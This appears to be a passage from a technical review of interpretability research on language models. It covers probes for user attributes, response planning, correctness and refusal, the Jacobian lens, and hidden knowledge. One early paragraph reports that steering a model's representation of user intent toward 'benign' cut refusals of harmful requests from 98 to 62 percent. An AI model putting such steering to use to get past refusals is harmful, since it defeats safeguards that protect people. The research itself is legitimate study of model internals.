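Experiments that change what a model represents about its user provide better evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, started from real conversations and asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as which income level was most likely. They treated the probabilities it gave to the options as its beliefs, whether or not these were true of the person. They then trained two linear maps, A and B:

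v = A h

new state = old state + B v

Here *h* is the state at the last token of the conversation, and *v* is a summary of it in 128 numbers. The second line applies to another copy of the model, which is given the question about the user but not the conversation, so all its information about the user must come through *v*. Training adjusts the maps until this copy gives the same answers as the original.

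To make the model represent a user as a woman, for example, Holmov and colleagues took the average *v* for users it represented as women, subtracted the average for those it represented as men, and added the difference to the model's state. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits flipped 78 percent of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13 percent for random vectors of the same size. The edits were far from precise, since they also flipped 37 percent of the answers about other attributes.

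These were answers to direct questions about the user, and the maps had learned from such answers too. Changes in ordinary replies are more informative. Edits to the user's attributes changed a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story. The paper gives these only as examples, but it measures refusals systematically. Llama refused 98 percent of a set of harmful requests, but only 62 percent after the researchers shifted the user's apparent intent from adversarial to benign. Random vectors and a change of gender had much weaker effects.

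This experiment may not isolate a belief about the user, because changing the direction for intent may also have changed how the model represented the request. More than half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts, in which a user's bad intent and a harmful request usually go together. The direction for intent was also almost the same as those for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner.

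Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on artificial cues work on real conversations. They followed *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which trains probes on short introductions by users. Probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations. A model's states may thus differ considerably between cases where a user says they are a student and cases where the model infers it from how the user writes.

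An estimate of the writer's education can improve a model's predictions of the vocabulary over the next 200 words. Training would reward that estimate for the same reason it would reward an estimate of how far a children's story has progressed.

### Attributes of an answer not yet written

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's states at the end of a prompt reveal about its reply. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. They recorded the states for each prompt, let the model reply, and then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict an attribute of the reply from those states.

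They predicted six attributes of the model's replies. The structural attributes were the number of tokens in a reply and the number of steps in a mathematical solution. The content attributes were which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The behavioural attributes were whether the model would answer an exam question correctly and whether it would rightly accept or reject a factual claim.

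The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones in the chat models, and less strongly in the base models. The probes for the other four attributes did better than random guessing. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately. Within each model family, larger models generally gave better results for structure and content. The probes also predicted reply length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

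Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans at least part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt. They leave open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen object that decoding an attribute is not evidence of a plan. In their test on animals in stories, which they based on Dong and colleagues' experiment, an intervention rarely produced the intended animal. It worked better in Llama 3 8B, the only model that both studies tested, than in the other models. Hanna and Ameisen add that the text before the animal rarely leads up to it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

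Dong and colleagues also followed two attributes, the animal and the correctness of an answer, through the reply. Their probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. They suggest that a model first forms an overall plan, then attends to local details, and finally returns to the plan. But they trained the probes on states from the end of the prompt, so the dip could instead mean that the same information takes a different form in the middle of a reply.

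Several of the attributes are so easy to predict from the prompt that random guessing is too low a baseline. In one multiple-choice question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas". A probe may be able to predict the model's eventual choice because the answer is obvious, even if the model hasn't chosen yet.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses probes on the states of four models to predict how many tokens a Qwen model will write in response to a problem. The probes did almost equally well on all four, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 between predicted and actual length. Other models' states can't contain Qwen's plan for its answer, so most of the information about length probably comes from the problem itself. The paper uses length as its measure of a problem's difficulty.

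A model's representation of difficulty may also affect the length of its output. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), interventions on attention heads linked to difficulty changed output length more than control interventions did. The direction of the change varied between models, so the heads don't simply make answers longer when a problem looks hard.

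### Does a probe for correctness only read difficulty?

A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may only be detecting whether the question is easy. Researchers usually score such probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that can tell only whether a task is easy would have an AUC of 0.90, but it could not predict which of the easy tasks the model will fail.

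When a model samples its tokens at random, a probe on the prompt can at best estimate the chance of success, because the state at the end of the prompt is the same every time, but one attempt may succeed and another fail. "Will be correct" then means only "is easy for this model". The probe can still be informative about the model itself if it measures more than how hard the task is for models or people in general.

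*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports that a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden state predicted whether the model's code would be correct with an AUC of 0.881. The test used 444 programming tasks, of which the model solved about 40 percent at the first attempt. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after the study removed the linear effect of prompt length from each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers.

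Prompt length is therefore not the main explanation, but it is only a crude measure of difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the study didn't compare the probe with difficulty ratings or with a classifier that reads the words of the task. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared a probe with such a classifier on tasks from the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Both predicted whether at least one of a model's five attempts would succeed.

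| Model | Linear probe | Words of the prompt | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The classifier in the third column uses only the words in the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they are. It came within 0.06 of the probe's score for two models and scored slightly higher than the probe for the third. These models differ from Qwen3-4B, and success in five attempts is a different target from success in one. Still, a similar classifier would probably have scored far above 0.657 in the Qwen3-4B study, which would have made the advantage of using internal states much smaller.

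A model's internal states add more to predictions of difficulty in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues used school competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, predictions from a probe on the model's states had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings and 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Predictions from the words of the problem had correlations of 0.72 and 0.47. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar correlation with the human ratings, up to 0.88, for models with about 70 billion parameters.

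How hard a problem is for people is thus easier to read from a model's states than how hard it is for the model. But the two kinds of difficulty differ. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The states must therefore contain information about difficulty beyond what students find hard, although that information could be about what is hard for language models in general rather than for this one in particular.

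More reasoning made the outcome harder to predict. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A probe with a hidden layer still reached 0.76, so some of the information may have remained in a form that is harder to read with a linear probe. With longer reasoning, the outcome can also depend more on steps that the model hasn't yet taken when it finishes reading the prompt.

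Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's states contain information about its own correctness that other models' states lack. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness either from its own states or from those of other models given the same question. A probe that detects only a question's general difficulty should do about as well with either. On the full test sets, other models' states predicted correctness as well as the model's own for all three models in mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions.

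These models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. So if Gemma's states help predict whether Gemma will succeed, they also help predict whether Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by looking only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states then had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematical ones.

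That factual advantage suggests that a model's states reflect whether it has recalled a particular fact. The advantage grew through the layers, as one would expect if recall happens gradually. Its size is less certain, because on questions where the models disagree, any information in Gemma's states about Gemma's own success points to the wrong prediction about Llama. This puts Gemma's states at a disadvantage in the comparison.

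Other evidence also suggests that models have little special information about their own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was better than a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama 3 70B had answered correctly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that the states of models that run the same layers repeatedly predict correctness before the models state an answer (AUC 0.758). When compared across questions, however, these states don't outperform every predictor that reads the visible text.

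A probe that reads only difficulty can still be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70 percent lower cost.

### Refusal as the model's own decision

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares correctness with refusal using the same states and much stricter baselines. The study asks 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations because the model states them as confidently as true ones.

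Kazei trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the prompt and compared them with four baselines. The baselines used, respectively, the question's words, simple features (such as length), subject area, and category of fact (a rough difficulty rating). The table gives the probe's accuracy minus the best baseline's for Qwen3-1.7B.

| What the probe distinguishes | Advantage in percentage points |
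|---|---|
| Correct answers from all others | 2.4 |
| The same, for facts from before the cutoff | 3.0 |
| The same, for obscure facts only | −2.5 |
| Refusals from confabulations | 7.4 |
| The same, for events after the cutoff | 9.6 |

The advantages for correctness were no larger than the usual variation between test splits, while those for refusal were about four times that variation. Kazei explains the difference by what each attribute depends on. The model's late states are the computation that determines whether it refuses, so they must encode this outcome. Whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation.

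The argument about refusal works because the model decides whether to refuse by the first token of its answer. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the state that produces the first token has to distinguish them from other answers. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for tokens, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The model therefore needs this refusal signal to predict the next token, and the signal is not evidence of surplus content. The model also determines the length of a reply and the animal in a story, but it may do so much later, so its states at the end of the prompt need not encode them.

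Interventions confirm that the signal mainly concerns how the answer opens. Pushing Qwen's state strongly towards refusal made 97 to 100 percent of its formerly wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, but only 30 percent became complete refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing it to start with the phrase, without changing its state, had about the same effect. A probe can therefore detect that a model is about to open with a refusal phrase, but the model may still go on to answer.

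In the other two small models, the size of the signal depended on how the model behaved. The advantage for refusal was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, and the 2.2 points were within the variation between test splits. Llama refused 97.5 percent of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, so there were few confabulations to compare with refusals.

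The code result is compatible with Kazei's claim about correctness, even though an AUC of 0.881 suggests that the states contain a great deal of information about whether a program will work. Kazei's baselines include the words of the question and a rough difficulty rating, whereas the code study controls only for length. The results from Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that most of what the code probe detects could be read from the words of the task. A direct test would compare the same probe with predictions based on the words and difficulty of its 444 tasks.

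Kazei's own results for Llama 3.2 3B are a more serious challenge. On two standard sets of factual questions, the model's states improved predictions of correctness by 24.9 and 21.3 points over the best baseline, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of this advantage remained when Kazei left out refusals, and a probe trained on one set of questions kept most of its accuracy on others. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but gained only 5.8 points on the first set.

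A model may represent an internal state that correlates with correctness, such as whether it has recalled the relevant fact, without representing correctness itself. Training can make this information useful. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei suggests that this training is the likely source of Llama's stronger signal. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Kazei's explanation remains a hypothesis because the models also differ in many other ways.

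The states may also reflect the model's own judgement of an answer more than the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where the two conflict. Lu read the states at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it. Lu then derived directions from correct and incorrect answers in one domain, such as mathematics, and tested them in another. In all eight comparisons across four models, the directions tended to rank incorrect answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged incorrect.

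Lu selected cases in which the model was confident in its judgement, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. The result also concerns finished answers, and the model's state at the end of a prompt may contain different information. But it supports Kazei's distinction between a model's judgement and the truth. A probe that follows the model's judgement would work well on most questions but fail when the model judges a wrong answer to be correct.

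## Concepts held in mind but not written

If a user asks a model to think about oranges while it copies a sentence about a painting, the oranges should leave no trace in what it writes, whereas an answer's length and mistakes eventually show in the text. To look for concepts that a model represents but doesn't write, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens lists the words that an internal state tends to make a model write, now or later, on average across contexts. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

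### How the Jacobian lens works

The simplest way to read a state from a middle layer is to apply the unembedding matrix to it directly, a method called the logit lens. Brauer and colleagues did this with the rows of dots. The method treats the state as if it came from the final layer, so it works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model may use a different direction for the same word.

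The Jacobian lens first translates the state into the form used in the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change in each number of the state at position *t* would change each number of the final-layer state, both at *t* and at every later position *t′*. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

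J = average of ∂f(t′) / ∂h(t) over all texts and all positions t ≤ t′

Here h(t) is the state at the chosen layer and f(t′) is the final-layer state. Each layer has its own J. To read a state *h*, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output steps:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

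Including later positions lets the lens find content that isn't needed to predict the next token, such as the Austin feature at "Texas". Averaging over texts removes effects peculiar to one text. In a quiz where Austin is option B, the same feature would raise the score of "B", but in most texts it would not, so "B" nearly disappears from the average.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction, so it is likely to skip intermediate steps. On a question with Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most often, although it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token.

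### The J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in a state, so with enough of these directions one could build any state at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as all the points of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no negative c

where the v's are any *k* of the directions and *k* is usually at most 25. The point in the J-space nearest to a state is that state's J-space component. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches the number of directions that are active above chance at one time. The J-space component never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's states.

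Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas because many of them stand for related words. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the lens at any one comma, even counting all layers together.

The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Its lists become meaningful after that, and in the last few layers they turn into predictions of the next token.

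### Copying one thing while thinking of another

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They used the lens to read its states at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In other layers, the lens showed words for the task itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery". In the final layers, it showed "edly", the next token.

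In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the token "ook", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next token.

Neither "orange" nor "seven" helps predict "edly", so both are unneeded features at that point. Unlike the Austin feature at "Texas", they aren't needed later in the reply either. They would become useful only if the user asked about them afterwards.

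To measure how often this happens, Gurnee and colleagues ran many such trials on Claude models of different sizes. They counted a trial as positive if the target was the lens's top word at any layer and any position. Although this criterion is generous, the target almost never met it without an instruction. With an instruction to think about the target, a substantial share of trials were positive, and this share tended to rise with model size. When the prompt described the target as irrelevant to the task, the rate was much lower but still above zero.

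Comparing a prompt that asks the model to think about something with one that has no instruction overstates the effect of asking, because much of the effect comes from the target appearing in the prompt. Mentioning the target was enough to make it the top word on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target left the rate about as high as a mention did. The model can still adjust how strongly it represents the target, but only wording that called the target irrelevant brought the rate well below the rate for a mention.

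Other experiments support the claim that instructions to think about something affect a model's representations beyond the effect of mentioning it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the same kind of effect without the lens, by comparing a model's states with a vector for the target word. Models represented aquariums less strongly when told not to think about them than when told to, but still more strongly than at baseline. This held in every model tested, regardless of ability. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that reads images wrote a fixed caption while imagining an unrelated object or trying not to think of it. Both instructions named the object, but the model represented 95 to 99 percent of objects more strongly when told to imagine them than when told not to think of them, across a wide band of later layers.

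Models can hold a concept this way before they learn to act as assistants. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with 40 concepts on the finished model and its base version, which had only been pretrained. In nearly every trial with either model, the concept was among the lens's top five words at some point in the copied sentence. Next-token training probably explains part of this, since a text that mentions citrus fruit is more likely to mention oranges later.

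### The part of a concept that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words the lens lists affect what the model does. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the model's state and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

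A stronger test compares the J-space with the rest of the model's representation of a concept. The researchers recorded the model's state when a user asked about a concept and subtracted its average state for other concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector, built from 16 directions, contained only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then swapped concepts along either this component or the remainder. In a third condition, they swapped along the remainder but held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, so later layers couldn't put the concept back into the J-space.

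A similar comparison involved questions that require an unspoken step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. Replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Unspoken step: top answer fits the new concept |
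|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The gap between 59 and 5 percent is large, but the naming task favours the J-space. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, and the task measures an effect on the next word. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size, which enlarged the J-space component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder because it was much smaller originally. The result shows that a change in the J-space is far more effective than an equally large change elsewhere, but it doesn't quite show that the J-space has most of the influence on the output of an unaltered model.

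The questions with an unspoken step give more convincing evidence, because "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction contains a little of the answer, "8", and swapping it changes the answer directly.

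A model can use the same direction to answer different questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 types of question, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

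A couplet completed by Sonnet 4.5 is an example of backward planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the next line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Hanna and Ameisen found backward planning only weakly in open models.

### A property in use and a property available for report

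Sometimes a model uses a property that the lens doesn't list. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as when its events took place. When predicting the next word of a past-tense passage, the model had to use the tense to continue correctly. It did so, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top ten words while it read the passage. The word did appear when the model had been asked when the events took place.

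The same happened with parts of speech. When the model had to supply the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but the lens did not list "adjective" at any position in the passage. When the model had to name the part of speech, the lens listed words for it at three positions. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in examples of British spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone.

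The properties a model has ready to report can therefore differ from those it needs to predict the next token. Predicting the next word requires the past tense, but the lens doesn't show it. The lens does show "orange", which isn't needed for the prediction. In the second condition, the question comes before the passage, so the model can prepare the word "past" for its later answer, and the lens detects this preparation. When the lens doesn't list a property, the model may still be using it in another form.

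The same distinction appeared when the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all the tasks, including the one that didn't depend on it, so a word's presence in the lens doesn't prove that the model is using it for the current task.

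The contrast was even clearer for line length. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing them in the J-space changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same change didn't affect where it broke its lines.

### What a model can do with the J-space suppressed

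Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the model could still write them. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the text stayed fluent.

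Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Scores on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the steps reduces the need to store them internally.

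The researchers interpret the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. But the model also did much worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. The tasks it could still do mostly let it choose from given options or copy from a passage, while those it did worse on required it to produce new words. Removing directions that promote words could damage such tasks directly, because the researchers kept only the directions for likely next tokens and not those for words needed later. The results therefore don't fully distinguish whether the model became less able to reason or less able to prepare an answer.

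In at least one case, a decision depended entirely on the remainder. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped a model's states between two conditions and measured how often the model gave an "accept" decision. Swapping only the J-space component left the acceptance rate between 0.450 and 0.467, compared with 0.467 without a swap. Swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole state. This held for J-space components built from 5 to 200 directions.

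### Outside commentary and replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which a small shared store makes selected information available to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues draw on this theory but take no position on whether models have experiences.

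Dehaene and Naccache see strong parallels between this store and the J-space, but also differences. For example, feedback loops in the brain keep information active over time, whereas a transformer passes it forward through a fixed number of layers. They proposed testing whether the J-space helps to carry information across a delay. In a version of this test for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with unrelated words in between. Preliminary results suggest that suppressing the J-space makes it harder for the model to supply the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent.

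Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single system. Some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little influence on each other. The lens would find both, because it selects any direction with a broad effect on later words.

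Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study that found linear representations of the board in Othello-GPT, is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results. His example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", much like "Austin" at "Texas". He attributes most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens.

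Nanda and two junior researchers tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens averaged over only 25 texts. Swapping items the model had been asked to name had a weak effect in the expected direction, and the copying experiments were moderately successful. The experiments on translation and spelling errors replicated. On facts with an unspoken step, however, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and involved pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related inside the model. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

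Nanda also doubts some of the finer claims about the structure of the J-space, because the results behind them may have other explanations or not hold for other models. He was surprised that telling a model to think about a word has more effect than telling it not to, and he can't explain the mechanism well. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, since it will miss important content and produce false positives.

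Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space depends on model size. A forum post, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failed attempt to replicate their work on that much smaller and older model.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction per token, so it can't show the full word for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this by building a version from the model's average states just before it would write each of about 12,700 common words. This version recovered longer words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes skipped the intermediate concepts and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does. Activation readers can describe states in whole sentences, but they take more compute and are more likely to include invented details.

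A model's vocabulary also affects what researchers notice. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". Nanda's team found these tokens in the lens when Qwen read lines whose genre was unclear, such as a line of verse that looks like prose. Claude might represent something similar without having a single token for it.

Even for single words, the lens gives an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those lists are noise from the averaging or content they fail to recognise.

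*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the averaging selects features that change slowly from token to token and affect the output, and confirms this in open models. A feature that matters only briefly, at one token, could therefore be hard to find. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the effects in the average come from nearby tokens and a few special positions, and proposes leaving out the other pairs of positions as noise. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that a single lens fails altogether in models that run the same layers repeatedly, but that a separate lens for each repetition works.

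The most basic limit is that the lens can detect only things a model could write, so it can't show that models hold only words in mind. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may dominate because they are a language model's only output, and predict that models that also generate images could hold visual content. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested two such models by turning their states into pictures. When Show-o2 was told to think of an object while copying a neutral sentence, some of its states produced pictures of that object. Of 105 successful readings, 97 came from the word "the", perhaps because the name of an object often follows it. When the model copied the same sentences without the instruction, the pictures almost never showed the object.

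## Hidden knowledge and how to elicit it

A model that represents oranges while it copies a sentence could presumably report this if a user asked. Other information is harder to elicit. A model may answer a factual question wrongly every time, even though a probe on its internal states can identify the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) calls this hidden knowledge and defines it in a way that experiments can test.

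### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The definition depends on a method S for scoring possible answers. For a question *q*, take every pair of a correct answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *b*. The model's knowledge, according to S, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

Knowledge of a fact is the average of K over all phrasings of the question. An average of 1 means the knowledge is complete, and random scores would give about 0.5.

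An external score may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than statistical noise.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Texas and gives Austin, Houston and Dallas probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). Austin outranks Dallas but not Houston, so K is 1/2. If a probe on the model's states scores the three answers 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, Austin outranks both wrong answers and K is 1. K depends only on the order of the scores, so 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 would also give a K of 1, although the probe would then rate every answer as almost certainly wrong.

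### Answers that models recognise but don't write

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represents a musician. They chose these facts because they are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model being tested and had another language model judge them. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64 percent of questions, so the researchers added it.

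The three external scores were the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's state after it had processed the question and the answer. The probe tested for whether the answer was correct, which a model seldom needs to represent in order to predict the token that follows the answer.

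The probe gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge an answer, so these models recognise correct answers better than they produce them.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The table compares Gemma's scores.

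| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

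Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. For 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9 percent of questions, they were all wrong, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every one of them once the researchers added it. That share was 7.2 percent when the researchers also required the model's probability of writing the correct answer to be below 1 percent.

This limits how much a developer can gain by sampling many answers and using a probe to select one. The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2 percent of the time on average. Selecting the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding the missing correct answers to the samples would have raised it to 32.0 percent.

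### Did the probe learn the answers from its labels?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores needed no training. They kept the facts in the training questions separate from those in the test questions, so the probe can't have learned from the labels who makes the Volvo B58. Halving the training data also made little difference.

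The probe could still have learned general rules for spotting correct answers. In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that prefers such answers would rank all eight pairs correctly without any knowledge of buses. The form of an answer might also be a clue. Every correct answer in the training set matched the wording of a reference database, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes a model's output more random. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer tidy names, and the correct answers the researchers added later were tidy names from the same database. A text baseline trained on the same pairs would measure how much these clues help.

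*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap. One probe was trained to predict the correct option, and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe picked the correct option more often than the model did in both model families tested, though it too was trained on labeled answers.

*LUMOS* (2026) objects that studies of such gaps rarely check a model's training data. If nothing in Gemma's training data connected the B58 with Volvo's bus division, the probe must have relied on some other clue.

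### Would a better question close the gap?

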